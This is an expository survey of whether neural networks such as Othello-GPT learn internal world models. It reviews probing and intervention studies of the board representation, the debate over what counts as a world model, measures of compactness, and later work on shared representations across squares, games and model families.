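# Internal world models in game-playing and language models, and whether they show compact structure

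## What a world model is and what would make one compact

In research on neural networks, a world model is an internal representation that a network uses to produce its output, and it represents the state of whatever the training data describe. The state is the set of facts that determine what can happen next. In the board game Othello, it consists of what is on each of the 64 squares and whose turn it is. Researchers disagree about which networks have world models, partly because they disagree about what counts as one.

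Othello is the best-known test case. Two players take turns placing discs, and each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the mover's colour. In 2022 Kenneth Li and his co-authors trained a network, Othello-GPT, on millions of games written as bare lists of moves (E3, D3, C5 and so on). They did not give it the rules or a board, but it learned to name a legal next move almost without error. It might do this by working out the position and applying the rules, roughly as a person would. Or it might rely on a very long list of regularities about which moves tend to follow which.

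Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain team, wrote in *Does AI Understand the World* (2023) that the network "did indeed build a world model" and that language models trained on human text surely build them too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Muddles about Models*, objected to a similar claim about language models and geography, arguing that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models".

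The near-perfect score on legal moves cannot settle whether the model has recovered the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model which allowed exactly the legal moves in every position would have recovered the game in full. But a model can be almost perfect at predicting legal next moves and have recovered nothing. The paper's example is a version of Connect-4 played on a grid seven columns wide and 1,000 rows high until the grid is full. A program that ignores the game so far and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Better evidence has to come from harder tests of behaviour or from examining the inside of the network.

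### Inside a transformer

Othello-GPT and today's language models are transformers trained by next-token prediction. A token is one item in a sequence, such as a move in Othello or a word or part of a word in text. Given a sequence, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, stress that we can infer little from this objective about how a network meets it. A network can improve its predictions by counting common word sequences, but also in other ways.

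The transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the sequence, weighted by what those positions contain. The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of many neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and, if the sum is high enough, adds its own fixed vector to the MLP's output, scaled by how strongly it fires.

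Each layer adds its output to a running total at each token position, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts this total into probabilities for the next token. If Othello-GPT represents the board anywhere, the residual stream is a natural place to look.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs. For Othello, they run the network on many games, record the residual stream after each move, and note what a given square, such as E4, held at that point. They fit the probe to these pairs and test it on new games. They keep the network fixed throughout and don't feed the probe's output back into it.

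A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe has a hidden layer of its own. As Melanie Mitchell (2025) explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, a powerful enough nonlinear probe could learn to decode the moves and work out the board itself, even if the activations held only a compressed copy of the move list. A linear probe is too weak to do that, but it can miss a state that the network stores nonlinearly.

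Even when a linear readout recovers information accurately, the network may not use that information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, give the analogy of throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word.

An intervention tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. Researchers change the activations during a run and check whether the output changes as predicted. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes an early case from 2017. Alec Radford and colleagues had trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and one of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held that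 neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

### A weak sense and a strong sense

In the weak sense, a network has a world model if it holds a state that a probe can read out and that the network uses. Li and colleagues give a precise version. Split the network's computation into two steps, f₁ from the input to some internal activations and f₂ from there to the output. Let w be the world (an Othello game), α(w) what the network observes of it (the list of moves), and φ(w) a simplified description of it (the contents of the squares). The activations contain a world model if there is a simple function g, for example a linear probe, such that

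g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

Applying the probe to the activations then gives the same board as looking at the game.

This alone would include trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions. The model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function extracts the same description straight from the input. It is "emergent" only if no equally simple function extracts that description from the output, since a network trained to report sentiment will contain a representation of sentiment. It is "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it predictably. The network only has to represent the current state, not simulate what an action would do.

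A world model in the stronger sense must have correct states, correct rules for how they change, and a grasp of both that carries over to new tasks. Vafa and colleagues' 2024 paper uses a set of states and the transitions between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined how a network extrapolates when it learns a new task from a little data. They reasoned that a network with the right world model should extrapolate in ways that respect that model's states. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes an environment's "dynamics, rules, objects, and underlying causal relations". In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by acting, a world model is usually a component that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Designers often build this component into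 the system, so nobody has to search for it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous".

Mitchell leans towards the strong sense of "world model". In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* she describes human world models as "compressed, simulatable" models that capture causes, and she uses a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT. The lowest level is a look-up table of stored answers. A map of the solar system can show which planet is nearest the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show both. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Mitchell puts the geography that researchers find in word statistics at the level of the map, and the tracking of who does what in a story at the level of the orrery. She knew of little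 evidence for anything like a simulator in language models. Ng's claim about Othello needs only the weak sense, so he and Mitchell can agree on much of the evidence and still disagree about what to call a world model.

Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, makes a further distinction within both senses, between systems that can only use the map they have and systems that can build a new one. Suppose two systems have the same map of six places and the same route-finding procedure, so they give the same answer to every question about that map. Both then receive reports on all fifteen possible connections between six places in a different environment. One builds a new map from the reports, while the other can only keep its old one. Questions about the old map cannot reveal this difference, however many a researcher asks. Wu accepts Ng's description if it means that Othello-GPT represents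 the board and uses that representation to predict moves. Read that way, the description gives no reason to think the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples. The strong sense does not require that ability either, because its "new tasks" are new questions about the same world.

### Compact representation and compact computation

A description is compact if it is much shorter than a list of the separate cases it covers. The word "compact" can apply to the state a network holds or to the procedure that produces that state, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

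Suppose a lamp is initially off and has two buttons: A switches it on or off, and B does nothing. A program receives a history of twenty presses, stores a single digit (1 for on, 0 for off), and then uses the digit to print "light" or "dark". The program could compute the digit by starting at 0 and flipping it at every A. Or it could look up the digit in a table of all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories.

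Both programs store the same state, a single digit that summarises the whole history. A probe reads the digit without error, and changing it changes what the program prints. The representation is therefore compact in both programs, but the computation is compact only in the one that flips the digit. The difference becomes visible at the twenty-first press, where the flipping rule still works but the other program's table has no entry.

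Li and colleagues' conditions allow the table because they require the probe g to be simple but do not limit f₁, the computation before it. That seems fine for a minimal definition, but it means that the computation producing a world model in the weak sense may contain any amount of clutter.

Real networks need not resemble either program. They can also rely on heuristics, which are rules that cover a small part of the inputs and are often but not always right. Mitchell's example is an image classifier for skin lesions that learned the rule "if there is a ruler in the photo, the lesion is malignant", because doctors' photos of malignant lesions more often included one. A bag of heuristics is a large number of such rules whose outputs are added together, with no single procedure behind them. Vafa and colleagues' 2025 paper uses the same contrast when it attributes "piecemeal heuristics rather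 than a compact world model" to a network.

Training can produce compact procedures as well. Beckmann and Queloz discuss "grokking", in which a network that has apparently only memorised its training examples suddenly starts getting new ones right, typically while measures of its internal complexity fall. They also expect compact mechanisms and heuristics to coexist in the same network, so a given network may well be partly compact.

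### Four questions

The argument over any particular network comes down to four questions:

1. Can a probe read the state out, above a floor?
2. Does the network use that state?
3. Is the state coherent, so that histories leading to the same state get the same treatment and histories leading to different states get different treatment?
4. Does a compact procedure compute it?

A network has a world model in the weak sense if the state of the world can be read out from its internal activations and the network uses that information. The strong sense also requires the model to be coherent, to have correct rules for how the world changes, and to transfer to new tasks. Neither sense requires the network's procedure to be compact, although many people take the phrase "world model" to imply that it is.

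**Readout.** The evidence is a probe's score on new data, but the score means little alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to set it between two reference points. The floor is the score that simple inputs reach on the probe's target without the computation in question. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the gap between them is the headroom. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

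U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Suppose a probe scores 0.6 where the ceiling is 0.9. If the floor is 0.5, then U = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, and most of the score could be reached without the network's work. If the floor is 0.1, the same score gives U = 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63. A probe that scores below the floor has a negative U.

For the Othello board, Garg's floor records which player placed each disc and ignores flips. That already gets 80% of squares right, against 46% for chance, so a probe at 80% is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. For language models, *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) uses static word vectors as the floor. Each word has one fixed vector, learned from which words occur near it, and Barenholtz finds that these vectors support much of the published readout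 of places and dates. A floor that leaves out some easy source of information inflates U, so Garg wants researchers to declare the comparison before they look at the scores.

Garg's method does not test whether the network uses the state it encodes, and a high U does not imply that it does. In the simplest counterexample, given by Li and colleagues, the activations have two parts, and the state is encoded in one while the rest of the network reads only the other. Interventions supply evidence of use. A successful intervention shows that the state affects some aspect of the output, but not that it determines the output. A failed one is harder to interpret, because layers read from and write to the residual stream at many points and an effective edit may have to cover several of them.

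**Coherence.** Suppose one in every thousand entries in the lamp's table is misprinted. A probe for the lamp's true state still scores 99.9%, and editing the digit still changes the printed word. But some pairs of histories that leave the lamp in the same state now get different answers. These faults barely affect an average over single cases, so finding them requires comparing what the network does after different histories, as Vafa and colleagues do in their 2024 tests.

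**Compactness.** With its misprints corrected, the table passes the tests of readout, use and coherence for every history of twenty presses, but its computation is no shorter. Direct evidence of compactness comes from finding the attention heads and neurons that produce the state and checking whether a short account covers them or whether each handles its own few cases. Inputs beyond the training range give indirect evidence, because tables and local rules tend to fail there. A procedure can be compact and still be wrong, like a program that always stores 0 for the lamp.

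## Othello-GPT: reading and editing the board inside the network

### The rules of Othello

Two players, Black and White, share an 8 × 8 board and a set of discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Columns are labeled A to H from left to right, and rows 1 to 8 from top to bottom. The game starts with black discs on D5 and E4 and white discs on D4 and E5, and Black moves first.

A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips every disc trapped this way. A player who can't trap any discs must pass, and the game ends when neither player can move. Whoever has more discs wins.

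The sample game in the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* begins with Black playing C4. White's disc on D4 now lies between black discs on C4 and E4, so it flips to black. White then plays C3, and the disc on D4 flips back to white because it lies diagonally between white discs on C3 and E5.

One move can flip discs along several lines at once, but only along lines that start at the new disc. In an example from *Othello* (Rose, 2005), Black plays on F8, leaving the white disc on E6 surrounded by black discs. The white disc does not flip, because it is not in line with F8.

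As a result, a record of who played where doesn't settle who owns each square. The order matters too. Here are two short games from the official starting position that differ only in the order of White's two moves:

| Move | Game A | Disc flipped | Game B | Disc flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Black | F5 | E5 | F5 | E5 |
| 2. White | D6 | D5 | F4 | E4 |
| 3. Black | C3 | D4 | C3 | D4 |
| 4. White | F4 | E5 | D6 | E5 |

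In both games Black has played F5 and C3, and White has played D6 and F4. But game A ends with D5 white and E4 black, and game B ends with D5 black and E4 white. In game A Black can play C5 next, which traps the white discs on D5 and E5 between C5 and F5, but in game B the same move is illegal because it traps nothing. A network that predicts legal moves from the list of moves must somehow account for flips.

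### The network and its training

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built Othello-GPT, a transformer with 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square a player can move to (the four centre squares are full from the start). The tokens are arbitrary labels, so the input doesn't indicate that C4 is next to C5, and it doesn't mark passes either.

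The main training set was 20 million games of random legal moves. The researchers trained a second version on 80% of about 140,000 championship games from two online archives.

The researchers tested each network on games outside the training set, checking at each step whether its top-ranked move was legal. The network trained on random games picked an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the one trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

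Li and colleagues tested whether the network could have memorised its training games. In their version of the game, Black's four possible opening moves are C5, D6, E3 and F4. (The official openings are C4, D3, E6 and F5, so their board appears to start with the centre colours swapped.) They trained another network on 20 million games, excluding all those that began with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it can't have been relying on memorised games. But the test doesn't rule out a large set of local rules, because a rule about three neighbouring squares learned from the other openings would work just as well after C5.

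These numbers have mostly held up. In 2026 Garg ran the released network on 1,000 new random games, and its top choice was legal in 99.94% of 58,992 positions. Just after a pass, the figure was 98.67%. This measure is lenient, because a network could rank a legal move first and still give a lot of probability to illegal ones. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gave to illegal moves stayed low for most of the game but rose towards the end, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

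### Reading the board

Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the residual stream at the latest move. They trained separate probes for each layer. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong on about 53% of squares.

Linear probes did poorly, with a best error rate of 20.4%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes did far better, misclassifying 11.3% of squares after the first layer. Their error rate fell steadily to 1.7% after the seventh layer, then rose to 4.6% after the last.

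Probing an untrained network tests whether the nonlinear probes were computing the board from the moves rather than reading it from the network. The untrained network's activations also carry information about the moves, but nonlinear probes on them were wrong about 26% of the time, hardly better than linear ones. Training must have made the board much easier to recover.

That leaves open whether the network added the board itself or only information that the probe combines into a board. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way", but this part of their account did not hold up.

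### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe got up to 99.6% of squares right on 1,000 new games. Their linear probes for black, white and empty got at most 75% right.

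This player-relative encoding suits the task because the network predicts moves for both sides, and the rules are the same for both. Storing squares as "mine" and "yours" lets the same computation work on every turn, whereas storing colours would require one way of finding legal moves for Black and another for White.

A little algebra shows why this defeats a linear probe for colour. Let s be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The player-relative label is m = s × t, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Suppose the network stores m and t. The colour is then

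s = m × t.

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, a·m + b·t + c, and call the disc black if the result is positive. The disc is black when m and t are equal (both 1 or both −1) and white when they differ. For each color, the two possible sums add up to 2c, so the sums can't be positive in both black cases and negative in both white ones. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product m·t, which is probably what the original nonlinear probes were doing.

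The linear colour probes could still detect empty squares. On average, about 47% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified all of them and chose black or white at random for the rest would score about 73%, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues found.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own 8-layer network and found the same pattern. Linear probes trained on colour labels scored about 75% at every layer, while those trained on player-relative labels scored 90.8% after the first layer and 99.5% in the last three. The encoding is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one training run.

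The poor linear scores of 2022 therefore came from the choice of labels. They showed that the network does not store colours in a linearly readable form, but it could still store the board that way using other categories. Any failed probe could have the same problem, since researchers have to choose the labels before they know how a network organises its information.

### Editing the board by gradient descent

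To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues intervened on it in 2022 as follows:

1. Give the network a partial game and run it as far as a chosen layer. Take the residual stream x at the latest move.
2. Use the nonlinear probes to read the board B from x. Choose a target board B′ that differs from B on one square, for example with E6 black instead of white.
3. Calculate a loss L that measures how far the probes' output is from B′, and move x a small step in the direction that reduces it: x′ = x − η · ∂L/∂x, where η sets the size of the step. Repeat this several times.
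4. Put the edited vector back and run the next layer. That layer also takes in unedited information from earlier moves, which partly undoes the change, so edit again after every remaining layer.
5. Count the moves that are legal on B′ and call this number N. Take the network's N highest-ranked moves, then add up the illegal moves among them and the legal moves that are missing.

Step 3 uses the same kind of loss as probe training, but gradient descent changes the activations instead of the probe.

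The researchers tested this on 1,000 positions that can arise in legal play. Scoring the network's unedited predictions against the edited board gave a null baseline of 2.68 errors per case on average. After the edits, the average was 0.12. Each wrong choice counts as two errors, because it includes an illegal move and omits a legal one, so 0.12 is about six wrong choices in 100 cases.

The edits worked best when they started after the fourth layer. Earlier layers have not yet formed a reliable representation of the board. If the edits start too late, the probes detect the new board, but the network has too few layers left to compute the new legal moves.

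A second set of 1,000 cases used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is more striking because the network can't have learned which moves follow these boards by memorizing games that led to them. The later layers seem to work out the legal moves from the stored board, even for boards the network never saw in training.

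The same edits can show which squares a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues edited each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the network's top predicted move fell. For the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. When a move trapped two discs in a line, only the one nearer the move mattered. This follows from the rules. If the farther disc changes colour, the nearer one is still trapped and the move stays legal, but if the nearer disc changes colour, the move traps nothing on that line.

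The championship network's predictions also depended on many other squares. The researchers attributed this to strategy, since expert players consider the whole board. But the network also represented the board less accurately, with nonlinear probes wrong on at least 9.4% of squares. It later did badly on tests of coherence, described in the section on taxi routes.

### Editing the board by adding a vector

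Gradient descent is a powerful tool, and one might worry that it finds strange activations that happen to produce the right moves. Nanda and colleagues replaced it in 2023 with a single addition. For each square, their linear probe supplies one direction in the residual stream for "mine", one for "yours" and one for "empty". To turn an opponent's disc into the mover's own, they added a multiple of the "mine" direction v for that square:

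x′ = x + η · v.

They made this addition at each layer, then scored the network's predictions as before. Editing only a few layers did not work well.

| Edit | Method | Errors without edit | Errors after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one square, reachable boards | Gradient descent (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change one square, unreachable boards | Gradient descent (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
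| Change a disc's owner | Vector addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | Vector addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc's owner after move 30 | Vector addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Reverse a flip made by the latest move | Vector subtraction (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.49 |

The simple method works as well as the complicated one, and it also works for removing discs. This is good evidence that the probe's directions are close to those the network uses. If the probe had found only a side effect of the network's computation, pushing along its directions should not have produced the right new set of legal moves.

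Edits after move 30 test whether the network relies on its internal board even when, as often happens by then, it computes the legal moves before the complete board can be read from its activations. These edits still change the predicted moves, so the network still uses the board, even if it also has shortcuts.

Nanda and colleagues also found that a linear probe could identify which discs the latest move had flipped. To test whether the network uses this information, they picked one of those discs at random and subtracted its "flipped" direction, which should make the network act as if the disc had not been flipped. Errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The edit clearly has an effect, but it is less reliable than changing a disc's owner directly.

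Together, the interventions show that Othello-GPT has a world model in the weak sense: it stores the board and uses it to predict moves. They do not show that it has one in the strong sense. Both groups changed a single square at the latest move and scored only the network's next prediction. They did not check whether the network would go on to flip the right discs from an edited board, or whether it treats different move orders that reach the same board in the same way. The edits also reveal little about how the network computes the board from the moves, because they begin with a board that it has already computed.

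### Smaller networks and other checks

Hazineh and colleagues trained networks with between one and eight layers. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, still chose a legal move about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from its activations. Probes applied after the first layer did about equally well whether the network had one, four or eight layers.

They also made a different kind of edit to test whether the networks used the board. They took a position with two possible next moves and played one. Then they edited the activations at a single layer to match the board that the other move would have produced. If the network uses the board at that layer, its predictions should now resemble those it makes when the other move is played. They averaged the results over 50 games.

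In the 8-layer network, the edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. At the last two layers it had no visible effect, although a probe could read the board almost perfectly there. The network has probably already used the board by that point, so the probe is reading information that no longer affects the output.

The edits also failed in the one-layer networks, but this may be weaker evidence than it seems. If the edit comes after the only layer, no attention or MLP remains to turn the new board into new moves, as at the end of the deeper network. Still, a network can apparently reach 95% legal moves without a stored board that it later uses. A network with four layers and one head per layer behaved much like the full-sized one, so few layers are needed.

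Hazineh and colleagues' edits had little effect late in the game, probably more because of their method than because of the network. They edited one layer, whereas Nanda and colleagues edited many, and the many-layer edits worked almost as well after move 30 as over all positions. This result casts doubt on Hazineh and colleagues' suggestion that the network might rely only on "surface statistics" late in the game.

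*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the move-prediction task with seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and also supported the hypothesis that the models learn a representation of the board. Cao and colleagues examined the original network for representations of the rules as well as the board. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and could separate three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, trapping no pieces, and moving out of turn. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested by intervention whether the network uses this information, so their results show only that it can be read out.

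### How much of the board can be guessed without flips

Appendix K.3 of Garg's 2026 paper builds up the 80% floor for the Othello board by adding three sets of simple inputs in turn. A square's location and the number of moves so far are enough to get 62% of squares right. Adding information about the last four moves raises this to 66%, and adding who placed each disc and how long ago raises it to 80%.

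Most of that 80% comes from empty squares, which are easy to identify from the list of moves. On occupied squares, accuracy from the same inputs is only about 64%, because many discs have changed colour since they were placed.

The best of the 2022 linear probes reached 79.6% accuracy, almost exactly what one can get by ignoring flips. Garg trained new probes on the released network, and the linear probe for colour scored 74%, below that baseline.

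With player-relative labels, the floor is about the same, at 81%, but the linear probe scores 99% and recovers 92% of the headroom. This strongly supports the 2023 account that the network's activations reflect the flips linearly.

The nonlinear colour probe falls in between, with 89% accuracy and 45% of the headroom. These figures probably understate the original result. Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than the earlier studies, and describes the scores as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe was right on 98.3% of squares, which would be roughly 91% of the headroom above the same floor.

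By the same rough arithmetic, the 90.8% accuracy that Hazineh and colleagues reached reading the board from the first layer of their 8-layer network would be about half the headroom. So a single layer gets many flips right, and the remaining layers account for the rest.

However, the floor ignores flips entirely. Garg points out that a floor that approximated flips with heuristics would be higher, so the network would recover less of the headroom.

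## Othello-GPT: separate directions for each square, or one shared scheme

In 2023, researchers used linear probes to describe Othello-GPT's board with 192 directions, three for each square, each consisting of 512 numbers. They trained the probe for each square separately, so their method would not reveal any relation between the direction for "C4 is mine" and the one for "D4 is mine".

Someone who knows what a square is and what it means to own one can combine the two ideas without learning 192 separate facts. If the network similarly built its directions from shared parts, a scheme shorter than the full list of directions would generate them all. Otherwise, the list might be the shortest description.

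### A probe made of squares and contents

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for parts shared by the directions for different squares. Their probe uses an idea Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, in which a neural network stores a structure as roles and the fillers that occupy them. In Othello, the roles are the squares and the fillers are the three possible contents of a square.

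The probe learns a vector r_s for each square s, a vector f_c for each content c, and a linear map M. The map turns the residual stream h into a small grid of numbers B, called the binding matrix:

B = M(h)

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c.

The content with the highest score is the probe's prediction for that square. The vectors r_s and f_c stay the same in every position, and only B changes.

Suppose each content vector has two numbers: (−1, 0) for "empty", (1, 1) for "mine" and (1, −1) for "yours". Multiplying C4's square vector by B also gives two numbers, say 2 and −1.5. The scores are −2 for "empty", 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 for "mine" and 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 for "yours", so the probe predicts "yours". The first number represents whether the square is occupied, and the second represents who owns the disc. The content vectors that Lee and colleagues obtained are arranged in much the same way.

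With 52 numbers per square vector and two per content vector, the probe gets 99% of squares right after the seventh layer, as the independent linear probes do. Multiplying out the formula gives one direction for each combination of square and content, and Lee and colleagues compared these directions with those of the linear probes. With 64 numbers per square vector, the two sets matched almost perfectly, but a probe of that size can reproduce any set of directions because every square can have its own row of B. A probe with 56 numbers per square vector can't do this, and its directions still matched closely.

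### How much shorter the scheme is

| Description of the board | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Three independent directions per square | 64 × 3 × 512 = 98,304 |
| Two independent directions per square | 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 |
| Square and content vectors (52 and 2 numbers) | 64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582 |
| Row, column and content vectors (8, 8 and 2 numbers) | 8 × 8 + 8 × 8 + 3 × 2 + 8 × 8 × 2 × 512 = 65,670 |

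Lee and colleagues' scheme uses 56,582 numbers, about 14% fewer than the 65,536 that linear probes need. A linear probe only compares the three scores for a square, so adding the same amount to all three changes nothing, and two directions per square are enough. Lee and colleagues explain this in an appendix, but their comparison counts all 98,304 numbers in the probes, which overstates the reduction at over 40%.

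The square vectors have 52 numbers each, so the directions for 52 suitably chosen squares determine the other twelve, each of which is a fixed weighted sum of the 52. This is some compression, but far from a few parts that generate everything. A scheme with separate vectors for rows and columns would be closer to how people name squares, but the version Lee and colleagues used for interventions has eight numbers for each row and each column. That is enough for every square to have its own entry, so this version provides no compression.

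To check whether any compression method would do as well as their own probe, Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probes with truncated singular value decomposition, a standard technique that ignores the division into squares and contents. At about the same size as their own probe, the compressed version got 85% of squares right, and it needed about 1.5 times that size to reach 99%. This suggests that the division helps, but the comparison isn't quite even, because they trained their own probe under its size limit and compressed the linear probes only after training.

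Lee and colleagues also used the new probe to edit the board. They swapped one content vector for another in B and translated the change back into the residual stream. The network's errors on 1,000 test positions fell almost to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. Edits with ordinary linear directions worked just as well. Both methods push the activations in nearly the same directions, so their success doesn't show whether the network itself represents squares and contents separately, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

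A network could also waste space by storing the board twice. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a test for a second copy after the fifth layer, which removed the two directions that a linear probe used for a square and then trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which the paper equates with chance, so the network seems to have only one linear copy of the board.

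### Board geometry in the square vectors

The better evidence for a shared scheme is that neighbouring squares tend to have similar vectors. The network could only have learned which squares are neighbours from the games. For each square with n neighbours, Lee and colleagues picked the n square vectors most similar to its own. About 60% of these belonged to true neighbours, and most of the rest belonged to squares in the same row, column or diagonal.

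They then sorted all 2,016 pairs of squares by how many rows and columns apart they are. These distances accounted for 54% of the variation in how similar the two squares' vectors were.

Some of this geometry could come from the positions rather than the network, because the contents of nearby squares are related in real games. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations. They gave each combination of square and content a random vector and added up the vectors for each position. Distance accounted for 24% of the variation with real positions, but only 3% with boards whose colours they had assigned at random.

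So the network's directions are related to one another, but almost half of the variation has nothing to do with distance. Knowing that neighbouring squares have similar vectors also isn't enough to calculate those vectors from the squares' coordinates.

### One network, several games

A network that learns several games could represent the board separately for each game or use one shared representation. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) tested this by training networks the size of Othello-GPT on pairs of games, with 20 million matches of each.

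| Game | Legal moves | Trapped discs |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | As in Othello | All flip |
| NoMidFlip | As in Othello | Only the outermost two flip |
| DelFlank | Next to one of the player's own discs | Disappear from the board |
| Iago | As in Othello, with scrambled move labels | All flip |

DelFlank also starts from a more spread-out position. The networks trained on two games learned both almost as well as networks trained on one, though Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once.

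They then trained separate linear probes for the two games in the same network and measured the similarity of matching directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity was about 0.95 for Classic and NoMidFlip in the early and late layers. For Classic and DelFlank it was about 0.67, but rose above 0.90 in most layers after one set of directions was rotated to match the other as closely as possible. Rotation in 512 dimensions is flexible enough that even random directions reach 0.68 this way.

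Interventions transfer between games better than the raw similarities suggest. Chawla and colleagues edited the network's representation of the board in one game using directions from the other game's probe, and the edits worked nearly as well as with the matching probe, even for DelFlank. The network evidently represents the board in much the same way in games with different rules.

The case is weaker for Iago. Before rotation, its directions are no more similar to Classic's than random ones are (0.03), but after rotation the similarity is 0.98. Chawla and colleagues also fitted a single rotation to activations from all layers. When they fed the network a Classic game and applied this rotation at any of the first seven layers, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. The two boards therefore have the same internal arrangement, as one might expect when a network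 learns the same game twice under different labels. But the network apparently stores the boards along different directions, so it isn't saving space by sharing directions between them.

Sharing is also limited where the rules conflict. The same moves can be legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. The more often a square's state differs between the two games, the more its directions differ between the two probes. At the last layer, how often the state differs accounts for 95% of the variation in how much the directions differ. The directions for "empty" are nearly identical, since a move fills the same square in both games.

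A few components in the fourth and fifth layers track which game is being played. Chawla and colleagues took sequences that could belong to either game and pushed these components' activations towards one game or the other. Without the push, moves legal only in Classic received 48% of the probability that the model gave to moves legal in just one game. This share rose to 68% or fell to 1%, depending on which game they pushed towards.

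Long sequences that fit both Classic and DelFlank almost always come from Classic. Chawla and colleagues expect only about 19 of 20 million random DelFlank games to still be ambiguous at move 10. On ambiguous sequences, the Classic probe got about 99% of squares right at the fifth layer and the DelFlank probe about 67%. The network's representation of the DelFlank board seems to degrade when that board is rarely needed.

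All this is good evidence that the network reuses the same directions from game to game. It is weaker evidence that the squares within a board share one scheme, because a network could reuse the same list of unrelated directions in every game.

### Comparing seven families of language model

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard tested whether different networks represent Othello similarly. They gave two networks the same partial games, recorded the final-layer vectors, and fitted a linear map from one network's vectors to the other's. In one version, they fitted the map using pairs of vectors from the same points in 1,000 games. In another, they did without these pairs and adjusted the map until a classifier could no longer reliably distinguish the mapped vectors from the target network's own. They scored each map by the average cosine similarity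 between the mapped and target vectors on test games.

Scores ranged from 69.2% to 97.2% across seven pairs of models. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence of a learned board than the earlier probes. That seems wrong, because neither the map nor the score involves the contents of any square. Two networks given the same moves could have similar vectors because both encode the latest move and the length of the game. Comparisons with untrained networks or mismatched positions would show how much similarity to expect without a learned board, but the paper reports neither.

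The networks in this comparison also played poorly. Each had seen only 20,000 games, and networks trained on that many random games chose an illegal move between 27% and 38% of the time. It would be odd if such networks gave the strongest evidence yet for an accurate internal board. It is also odd that, for BART and Mistral on random games, the map fitted without matched pairs scored 97.2% while the one fitted with them scored 79.1%, even though the second had more information.

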